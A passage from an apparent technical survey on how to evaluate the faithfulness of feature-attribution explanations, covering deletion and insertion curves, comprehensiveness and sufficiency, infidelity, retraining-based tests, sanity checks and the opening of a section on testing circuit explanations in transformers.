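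One way to summarize the results is the area under the curve of output against amount of input removed, which uses every step and needs no cut-off. Another is the share of features that must be removed before the prediction flips, which is easier to explain to a non-specialist but depends on a single point of the curve.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such curves. The deletion curve starts from the full input and removes features from the most important down. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds them in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the areas as averages, where N is the number of features and S_k is the set of the k top-ranked ones:

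- Deletion = (1/N) × Σ f(x without S_k), for k from 1 to N. Lower is better.
- Insertion = (1/N) × Σ f(x with only S_k), for k from 1 to N. Higher is better.

The table applies them to f at (1,1,1,1), with zero as the replacement value. The first order follows from either correct attribution, (3,1,1,0) or (3,2,2,0), if the researcher breaks the tie between x2 and x3 by index. The second wrongly puts x2 and x3 ahead of x1.

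| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion | Insertion curve | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4.00 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 5, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3.00 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 5, 3.25, 1.83, 0.75, 0 | 1.46 | 0, 0.75, 1.83, 3.25, 5 | 2.71 |

The correct order does best on both scores. The last row is a negative control. The wrong order there does slightly worse than a random one on deletion, because the second step, removing x3 after x2, doesn't change the output.

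The scores depend only on the order of the features. They cannot distinguish (3,1,1,0) from (3,2,2,0), or either of them from (100,1,1,0).

Published scores are hard to compare unless they use the same definitions. Joining the points of the deletion curve with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives 1.125 and 2.125 instead of 0.50 and 1.50. The gap between the two orders is the same, and the difference between the formulas becomes negligible with thousands of steps. Differences in which features are removed first remain however many steps there are. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes deletion in the usual way, but its printed formula removes the least important features first. For the order 1, 2, 3, 4, that gives outputs of 5, 5, 3, 3, 0. If insertion uses the same replacement value, this is the insertion curve read backwards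 and adds no information.

In the first published comparison, which used ImageNet photographs and a standard network called ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694. RISE has a built-in advantage here because it finds important pixels by setting random areas to zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero.

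They did not include a random ranking, but *Look at the Variance!* did. The random ranking had a better insertion score than Input×Gradient on three of the paper's four networks. It also beat occlusion, which hides one area at a time, on three of the four.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers more often use two scores that *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined alongside its human-marked rationales. Let R be the set of words an explanation selects, and m the model's probability for the class it originally predicted.

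- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R). Higher is better, because removing the important words should lower the model's confidence.
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone). Lower is better, because the important words should be enough for nearly the same prediction.

If we use the raw score f in place of a probability, an explanation that puts x1 first has a comprehensiveness of 5 − 2 = 3 for its top feature. With x1 alone the score is 3, so sufficiency is 5 − 3 = 2. For an explanation that puts x2 first, comprehensiveness is 5 − 3 = 2 and sufficiency is 5 − 0 = 5, because x2 contributes nothing without x3. The explanation that puts x1 first is therefore better on both measures.

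An explanation that selects the whole text gets a perfect sufficiency of zero, so a fair comparison needs selections of equal size. DeYoung and colleagues first fixed the number of words at the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also used a version that needs no annotations, in which they averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These are their averaged scores for two of the datasets, film reviews and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs:

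| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME has the best score in every column, but like RISE on images, it has an advantage because it works by removing parts of the input, as the test does. The other rows again need to be compared with the random row. On film reviews, attention has nearly the same sufficiency as LIME and is far better than random, but on e-SNLI it is worse than random.

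Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident after losing the supposedly important words. On a dataset of medical trial reports, attention scored −0.002 and random explanations scored −0.001. The model predicted poorly on this dataset, with an F1 of 0.429. DeYoung and colleagues found that explanations of weak models tended to differ little from random ones, so here too the model may be the cause of the low score.

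### Infidelity

None of these scores checks the size of an attribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced a measure that does. It treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change, and averages the squared error over many random perturbations:

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the attribution, I is the amount subtracted from each feature, and φ·I is their product summed over the features. Lower scores are better.

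Suppose I removes one of the four features at random. The true drops are 3, 2, 2 and 0, so the attribution (3,2,2,0) predicts all of them and has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values (3,1,1,0) are off by 1 for x2 and for x3, which gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. This does not make the Shapley values a worse explanation, because the result depends on how many features are removed together:

| Features removed at random | Infidelity of (3,1,1,0) | Infidelity of (3,2,2,0) |
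|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| All four | 0 | 4.00 |

The attribution (3,2,2,0) adds up to 7, which overstates the drop when all four features are removed, because the score can fall by only 5. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves more generally that many existing methods are optimal for infidelity under some particular perturbation. The choice of perturbation may therefore determine which method scores best, so researchers have to justify it by the question the explanation is meant to answer.

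The formula also treats φ as an effect per unit of change, like a coefficient, rather than a contribution. The two are the same here because every feature equals 1. But if the model is 3·x1 and x1 is 2, the contribution is 6, and the formula gives a drop of 6 × 2 = 12 when x1 is removed, although the true drop is 6. The researcher has to divide such contributions by the amount removed before computing infidelity, or a correct explanation will score badly.

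Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Removal may also create out-of-distribution inputs, and some researchers retrain the model to try to correct for this.

### Language models

A language model such as Llama writes one token at a time, each depending on all the text before it, so there is no single class whose probability one could track. A prompt with words cut out may also be unlike anything in the training data. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) adapts input removal to such models by building on two scores, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, from Zhao and Shan (2024).

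Soft-NS and Soft-NC correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they remove tokens at random, with probabilities based on the attributions. The researcher first scales the attributions to lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the researcher then keeps each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with a probability equal to its attribution, and otherwise sets it to zero. A token with an attribution of 0.9 is therefore kept 90% of the time. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so important tokens are usually removed.

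The researcher then compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

H = (1/√2) × √(Σ (√p_i − √p′_i)²)

Here p_i and p′_i are the two probabilities of token i. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. D is the distance after random removal, and D0 is the distance when all the embeddings are zero. Soft-NS = max(0, D0 − D)/D0, with D measured after keeping the important tokens, and Soft-NC = D/D0, with D measured after removing them. Higher is better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

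Huang and Chan noticed that a method with larger attributions keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients kept 18, and Value Zeroing, which zeroes each token's representation in turn and measures the effect, kept 8. Soft-NS cannot be measuring faithfulness, because random attributions scored 0.132, higher than every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and kept 62 words.

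Their correction raises all of a method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the tokens. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the Shapley values (3,1,1,0) become (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0) and would keep 1.67 of four tokens on average, while (3,2,2,0) becomes (1, 0.67, 0.67, 0) and would keep 2.33. Keeping an average of two tokens requires α = 0.63 for the first and α = 1.71 for the second, which turns both into (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). This makes the comparison fair, but the two attributions now get the same corrected score.

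Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random removals at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve. For classification, they score the step at which the model writes the label. For longer answers, they score every fifth generated token and average the results. They test eight methods and random attributions on two models and five datasets.

Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected Soft-NC on both models, but Soft-NC can exceed 1, so a single dataset can dominate the average. On one of the models, scores for BoolQ, a question-answering dataset, ran from 1.56 to 2.40, while no score on the other four datasets was above 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls from first to fourth on that model. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM combines, separately for each dataset and model, whereas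 most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

The paper also reports ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which remove 5% of the tokens at a time and record how often the predicted class flips. Because the scores measure flips rather than probability, a high deletion score and a low insertion score are good, the reverse of the usual directions.

### How results for images are reported

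Schinagl and colleagues provide a fairly complete example. They evaluated explanations of vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They scored each explanation with three replacement values (black, the average colour and a blurred copy) and averaged the results. They reported results separately for the class the model predicted and the correct class, since the two classes differ when the model is wrong. Some of their results for the predicted class are below, including those for their own method, AHA. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, and TIS removes subsets of patches.

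| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion − deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.2124 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 0.3686 | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.4961 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.4731 | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.5271 | 0.547 |

Reporting both the deletion and insertion curves is useful because they test the model in different conditions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. Averaging over three replacement values makes the result less dependent on any one of them. It can also hide the fact that a method does well with only one value, so Schinagl and colleagues give the separate figures in a supplement. The table's main omission is a random ranking.

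### Methods trained on the score

AHA has a further advantage over most of the methods in the table because it is a network that Schinagl and colleagues trained to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Its deletion and insertion results therefore mainly show that the training worked. The refined version also takes three more training steps on the image it is about to explain, using the same two scores.

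Møller and colleagues trained a similar network, Ra-NEM, which takes the internal representations of the model being explained as input and gives every pixel an importance. The explained model's weights stay fixed. During training, the program picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k most important pixels, replaces the others and runs the model on the result. It then adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the original class. Since every k is equally likely, repeating this amounts to maximising the average height of the insertion curve. Over four image classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, though on one of the four it scored 0.139 lower than RISE.

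Training a method on a score is a problem when a map can score well without being faithful. Suppose a certain scatter of black dots makes a classifier predict a different class. A map that ranks the pixels at those positions first will have a steep deletion curve, because blacking them out creates the dots, even if the original pixels had no influence on the prediction. An ordinary method is unlikely to find such a pattern by accident, but training on the deletion score steers a method towards it. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried to reduce it by training on regions instead of single pixels, varying the size and position of the regions, and penalising isolated peaks.

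Changing the model can also change the scores. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds the insertion and deletion scores to the predictor's training, so better scores afterwards may come from a change in how the model responds to removal rather than from a better explanation method.

Møller and colleagues argue that if one accepts these curves as the measure of faithfulness, it makes sense to optimise them directly. Their other checks are less independent than they appear.

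- They varied the replacement value between noise, zero and blur. Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients each time, but it had trained on all three. Its lead over RISE also shrank from 0.199 with zero to 0.063 with blur.
- They measured how much of the image one has to remove before the prediction flips. On ResNet50 this was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE. It is another removal test, and it used zero as the replacement value.
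- They added small amounts of noise to the input, and Ra-NEM's maps changed the least. A map that never changed at all would do even better.
- They randomised the model's weights, and the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.051). This shows that the maps depend on the model, which Møller and colleagues call unsurprising, since Ra-NEM reads nothing but the model's internal representations.

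Schinagl and colleagues also made a somewhat more independent comparison, using a score that AHA had not been trained on. They dimmed each pixel according to its attribution and measured the average percentage drop in the model's confidence. On the model in the table, TIS did better than the refined AHA, with a smaller drop (11.2% against 12.5%), although it had done worse on both deletion and insertion. On a second model with larger patches, the refined AHA did better (7.8% against 9.7%).

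A stronger check would keep one replacement value out of training and use it only for scoring. An even better test would score explanations against a different reference, such as the FunnyBirds images or artificial words that the model is known to rely on. Learning to exploit the deletion score should not help a method do well on that test.

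## Why removal scores conflict and which corrections help

In the earlier four-feature example, which attribution gets the better infidelity score depends on how many features the researcher removes at once. It is (3,2,2,0) when the researcher removes one feature at a time and (3,1,1,0) when the researcher removes all four together.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict, although they never do on f. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a different score on four yes/no features. It equals 20 at (1,1,1,1), and removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compared three attributions, using the top two features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

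| Attribution | Infidelity, single removals (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12,3,2,1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2,4,3,1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2,1,4,3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features, x1 and x2, gives an output of just 1. The third ranks x3 and x4 highest. Removing them leaves only x1 and x2, so the output falls to 1, which gives the third attribution the best comprehensiveness.

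Adding a feature never lowers this score, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict even when a model behaves normally. They conflict only if features interact. When a model simply adds up its features' contributions, the two measures always agree about selections of equal size, because the remaining features contribute whatever the selected ones don't.

### Three choices inside every score

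Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices the researcher makes: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight published measures in these terms and checked that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the first two choices, and even measures with the same aim can differ in detail. OpenXAI's PGI score is the absolute change in the output when noise is added to the top features, while comprehensiveness keeps the sign of the change. If altering a word raises the model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, the explanation scores 0.3 on PGI and −0.3 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better on both.

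One ranking of features may not be best at every selection size, and combining results across sizes can hide this conflict. Møller and colleagues note that a single ranking can be best at every size only if the best n features are always among the best n + 1. Suppose the coefficient of x1 in f were 1.5 instead of 3. The best single feature to keep would be x1, with a score of 1.5, but the best pair would be x2 and x3, with a score of 2. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 would get a higher insertion score than the order 2, 3, 1, 4 (2.5 against 2.25), although the second order would be better for a reader who sees only the top two features.

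Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures test different claims, rather than measuring one quantity badly. A list of highlighted words could mean that the output depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it, and the two claims need different tests. This is persuasive for the eight measures they examined. But they included only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it is unsurprising that all eight share that standard of accuracy. Their argument doesn't cover tests that retrain the model or alter its internal parts.

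### Reasons for refusing a loan

US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give notice of the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues used this requirement to examine a procedure proposed by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

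In the example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Drop when replaced alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| High utilisation | 4 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

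The first two factors interact in the same way as x2 and x3 do in f. A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries under the Shapley ranking, but credit history and utilisation under the other ranking.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation figure were a mistake, the Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help as much as changing the credit history and more than any other single change. But an applicant who fixes both problems named in the Shapley notice gains 5.5, compared with only 4 for the other notice. Single replacement also fails to credit two factors that each trigger the same penalty on their own, like x1 and x4 in the "either" model.

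They argue that the purpose of the notice narrows the choice of reference profile, which serves as the replacement value, but they do not settle which ranking a lender should use. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the reference should be someone near the approval threshold. The regulator's official interpretation gives a similar example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable.

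### Inputs the model has never seen

In tests of image or language models, the purpose of the test rarely determines the replacement value this clearly, and the choice also creates technical problems. Removing x1 alone from (1,1,1,1) creates a record that never occurs in the data, and training constrains a network's output only on inputs like those in the data.

For example, the model h = f + 10·(x4 − x1) fits every record perfectly, since x1 and x4 are equal in every record and the extra term is therefore zero. Removing x1 from h raises the score from 5 to 12. The data did not determine this behavior of h, and removing x1 from another network trained on the same records might lower the score. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to tests on out-of-distribution inputs partly because the results depend on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

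Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a model may do badly on an altered image either because the removal took away information it needed or because the image was unlike its training images. The deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the replacement value affects the ranking of explanation methods. They scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using eleven replacement values. These included black, the average colour of the dataset or the image, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and scrambled frequency components. They repeated the test on a vision transformer with 6,000 explanations and nine values.

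On both networks, the deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement value that Picard and colleagues consider it unreliable for comparing methods. The insertion ranking was much more stable on ResNet50, though somewhat less so on the transformer.

They warn against treating this stability as evidence of accuracy. At each step, they measured how far the altered image was from its nearest neighbour in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. They attribute this to insertion starting from an entirely artificial image. Insertion therefore gives higher scores to maps that quickly bring the image close to the training data in the network's representation, and this effect may depend little on which artificial image is used at the start.

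They also ran the network on images filled only with the replacement value. For most of the values they tried, it confidently predicted some class. The network can therefore treat an image that looks blank to a person as evidence for a class. Anyone who reports removal scores can do this check, which takes one run of the model per replacement value.

The replacement value can change the best deletion order even in a linear model. Suppose a model computes 2·x1 + 4·x2 and the input is (1, 0.6). Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 2.4, so the best deletion order starts with x2. If the replacement value is 0.5 instead, the drops are 1 and 0.4, so the best order starts with x1.

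Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, setting features to zero makes Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE optimal. They also claim that adding noise between 0 and 1 makes the plain gradient optimal, but the proof appears to have a sign error. This noise raises features on average, so changing the features with the largest weights first raises the output fastest, which is the worst result on deletion. Their general point that the best method depends on how features are changed still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, but also on the feature values when features are set to zero.

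One proposed remedy is to use the difference between the insertion and deletion scores. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that this made rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues tested it with ten replacement values and twelve methods, and found it as unstable as the separate scores. Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier study lacked replacement values that remove a lot of information.

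Their own remedy is to generate a replacement image for each network by adjusting an image until the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no information. This image removed information more effectively than the standard values while staying closer to the training data. That improvement does not show that the resulting rankings are more accurate. Testing that would take a model with known important features, such as one trained on FunnyBirds. Each network also gets a different replacement image, which makes scores harder to compare between networks.

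### Unequal amounts of information

Two explanations can also get different scores because one leaves more of the input in place. On film reviews, random attributions ranked near the top on Soft-NS because they kept more of the text. When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected share of the text, random attributions ranked last for both language models.

The correction did less for Soft-NC, which removes the important words. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, random attributions still beat all eight methods on one model and all but one on the other. Huang and Chan also found that, on SST-2, most methods beat random attributions on Soft-NS only when between about 50% and 65% of the text was kept. They leave open whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly. The altered text may also still be unnatural, since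 the correction only equalises how much of it remains.

Equalising how much of the input stays visible takes little compute and doesn't alter the model, so there is little reason not to do it. Even small differences in this amount can affect the scores. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of video classifiers by inserting or deleting from 1/16 to 14/16 of each clip, so on average 47% of the clip was visible during insertion and 53% during deletion. This difference probably explains why random maps scored about −0.03 on insertion minus deletion instead of the expected zero.

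### What realistic inputs cannot reveal

Several corrections are meant to keep the altered inputs close to the training data. However, a test that uses only such inputs cannot distinguish f from the earlier model g = 3·x4 + 2·x2·x3. The table shows the measured effects of x1 and x4 at (1,1,1,1).

| How the researcher removes a feature | f: effects of x1 and x4 | g: effects of x1 and x4 |
|---|---|---|
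| Set it to zero | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| Fill it in from the other features | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Remove it from all records and retrain | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Setting a feature to zero shows which feature each model uses, but it produces an impossible record. The other two methods avoid impossible records but don't show which feature is used.

**Filling in** replaces a removed feature with a likely value given the others. Since x4 is 1, the likely value of x1 is also 1, so the input doesn't change. For images, a generative model can paint over the removed area. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow around it. A good explanation highlights the snow, but the generative model paints new snow in its place and the output stays the same, so the explanation scores badly. In another example, one explanation picked pixels at random and another picked them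 in a more structured way, but their deletion scores were identical because the generative model restored much the same picture for both.

Hooker and colleagues introduced a retraining method called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The researcher replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the explanation scores. Because the new network was trained on such images, its errors are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with them.

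When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random and retrained a ResNet-50, it still classified 63.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.7% for intact images. Photographs therefore contain much redundant information, and much of the performance lost in ordinary deletion tests may come from the altered images being unfamiliar to the model. By this test, the gradient and Integrated Gradients were no better than a random ranking of pixels.

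But ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. In the four-feature data, a model retrained without x1 will use x4 and lose no accuracy, so x1 looks unimportant even though f depends on it. ROAR measures whether an explanation finds information that is hard to replace, which is a property of the data. It also takes a lot of compute, since testing eight methods at five levels of removal with five seeds means training 200 networks.

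A further problem with retraining is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If an explanation correctly marks a bird, the removal leaves a bird-shaped patch of grey, and the new network can learn to recognise birds from that shape. Accuracy then stays high, and the explanation gets a lower score because it was precise. The same can happen in a table. If an explanation removes x2 from records with high labels and x3 from the rest, the retrained model can infer the label from which column is blank.

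Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias) to reduce it. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the removed area harder to detect. It tests the original network without retraining, and they report that it needs up to 99% less computation than ROAR. They also found that rankings of attribution methods became more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. However, neighbouring pixels partly restore what the researcher removed, especially in small or smooth areas. ROAD also needs features with meaningful neighbours, which columns in a table usually lack.

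In *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), the researcher briefly trains a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. These gaps do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak information from one to the copy. To score an explanation, the researcher removes only a random portion of the features it selected, small enough that the copy has seen similar gaps in training. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did.

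This is good evidence that the score detects when an explanation gets worse, but it doesn't show whether an explanation of the original model should be judged on the copy. Training with missing inputs encourages a model to use x4 whenever x1 is missing. Training f this way would tend to produce something like 3·max(x1, x4) + 2·x2·x3, the "either" model from the earlier table, whose output barely changes when only x1 is removed.

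Training the model on inputs that have parts removed, as in FunnyBirds, avoids the mismatch because the researcher explains and tests the same model. This works well for a benchmark, but it can't be applied to a model that someone else has already trained.

For models that process a list of tokens, the researcher can instead leave tokens out, so there is no replacement value to choose. This shortens the model's input and may change which explanation scores better. Trędowicz and colleagues weakened a step in their method that plays down regions where the network's layers disagree. On one video dataset, this improved the spatial score when they replaced the removed patches with the clip's average colour (a standardised difference of +5.2) but worsened it when they left the patches out (−3.1).

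The right correction depends on the question. The most direct way to find out which features a particular trained model uses is still to set features to several different values and report each result, even though this gives the model unfamiliar inputs. ROAR is better for finding which features carry information missing from the rest of the data.

### Scores from different models

Removal scores also depend on the range of the model's output. Adding 10 to f leaves the attributions unchanged but raises the best deletion score from 0.50 to 10.50. Scores for classifiers differ in a similar way, because a confident model's predicted probability can fall further than a less confident model's. A better average score on one model than on another therefore doesn't show that the first model's explanations are more faithful.

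The simplest normalisation rescales each curve so that the intact input scores 1 and the fully removed input scores 0. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each explanation with the best and worst possible removal orders for the same model and input. The researchers found that this could radically change published comparisons between models.

For f at (1,1,1,1), the best of the 24 orders has a deletion score of 0.50 and the worst has 2.75. The order 2, 3, 1, 4 has a deletion score of 1.50. On a normalised scale from 0 for the worst order to 1 for the best, it scores (2.75 − 1.50)/(2.75 − 0.50) = 0.56. The average over all orders is 0.57 on this scale, so an explanation can score above the midpoint and still be slightly worse than the average random order.

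Ten features can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so for most inputs the researcher has to search for good and bad orders without trying them all. Normalisation also becomes unstable when no removal changes the model's output much, because the divisor is then close to zero.

### Explanations that ought to fail

Negative controls guard against all of these problems with the least effort. A random ranking is often too easy to beat, though, because random pixels are scattered across the image while real explanations tend to form patches near the centre. A fixed map that peaks at the centre is a harder test.

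Trędowicz and colleagues used both controls. The table gives insertion minus deletion for two of their video datasets, with patches ranked within each frame. The last column gives the correlation between each method's maps before and after all the model's weights were randomised. MambaLRP traces the output back through the network layer by layer, and Layer-CAM combines internal activations with gradients.

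| Map | Something-Something | COIN | Correlation after randomising weights (Something-Something) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.032 | 1.00 |
| Fixed centre | 0.101 | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.01 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.06 |
| READ | 0.364 | 0.467 | 0.06 |
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.564 | 0.05 |

On Something-Something, the centre map, a control that does not use the model, scores about half as high as Integrated Gradients. On COIN it scores almost zero, so the control's result on one dataset cannot be assumed to hold on another.

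They also tested clips of pure noise, which contain nothing to explain. MambaLRP consistently gave early frames more importance, with a correlation of −0.72 between a frame's position and its score, compared with 0.07 for READ. This suggests that MambaLRP favours early frames whatever they contain, but the networks themselves may rely more on early frames because they process the first frame last, just before the classifier uses the result.

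The last column of the table comes from a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made popular in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, hardly changed when they randomised the upper layers. They also noted that some explanations resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network. People may find these outlines convincing because they trace the object.

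Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the test's results came from the tasks and not from the explanation methods. For instance, if every image shows one object on an empty background, the maps for many different networks may highlight the object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) made two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and strong signals from them are still likely to influence the output strongly, so a faithful map should still partly resemble the original. Second, they showed that uninformative, noisy maps easily do well on the test. The random control in the table has a correlation of 1.00 only because Trędowicz and colleagues kept the same random map throughout. With a new random map each time, the correlation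 would be close to 0, which the test would count as almost perfect.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) responded with two revised versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One averages each explanation over slightly altered copies of the input, so that noise in the maps affects the comparison less. The other randomises all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, which avoids comparing two maps for similarity. These changes address the technical objections, but the test still doesn't measure faithfulness.

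The test can still rule out methods. A map that stays the same after every weight has changed cannot reflect what the network learned. A low correlation is much weaker evidence and is no basis for ranking methods. For example, Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlation of the four methods in the table, but also the lowest score on Something-Something and the second lowest on COIN.

### What to report with a removal score

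- The claim under test: that the output depends on the selected features, that they are sufficient for it, or that the attributions predict the size of the change.
- The output that the researcher tracked, and whether the scores come from the original model, a copy or a retrained one.
- The size of the units removed, the number of steps, and how much of the input each method kept.
- A separate score for each replacement value, along with the model's output on an input made up entirely of that value.
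- The exact formula, including any normalisation.
- The scores of a random ranking and a content-independent map on the same inputs.

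## Testing explanations of a model's internal parts

Removal tests change a model's input, but to test an explanation of a model's internal parts, researchers have to change those parts. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. The numbers a network computes for a given input are called its activations.

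Researchers often claim that a circuit, a subset of a network's components, carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They also often claim that a direction in the activations, a weighted combination of the network's internal values, represents a concept. Many of these directions come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each of these directions, also called features, represents one concept.

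The problem with x1 and x4 in the four-feature example also affects claims about concepts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to them could stand for "doctor" or "male", and no sentence from that text can settle which. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise caution about drawing conclusions from information found in a network's activations. A network can carry information that it never uses, so researchers need to intervene on that information to test whether the network uses it, ideally in a network whose mechanism they already know.

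### Compiling a program into a transformer

The surest way to know how a network works is to specify its mechanism in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to parts of a transformer.

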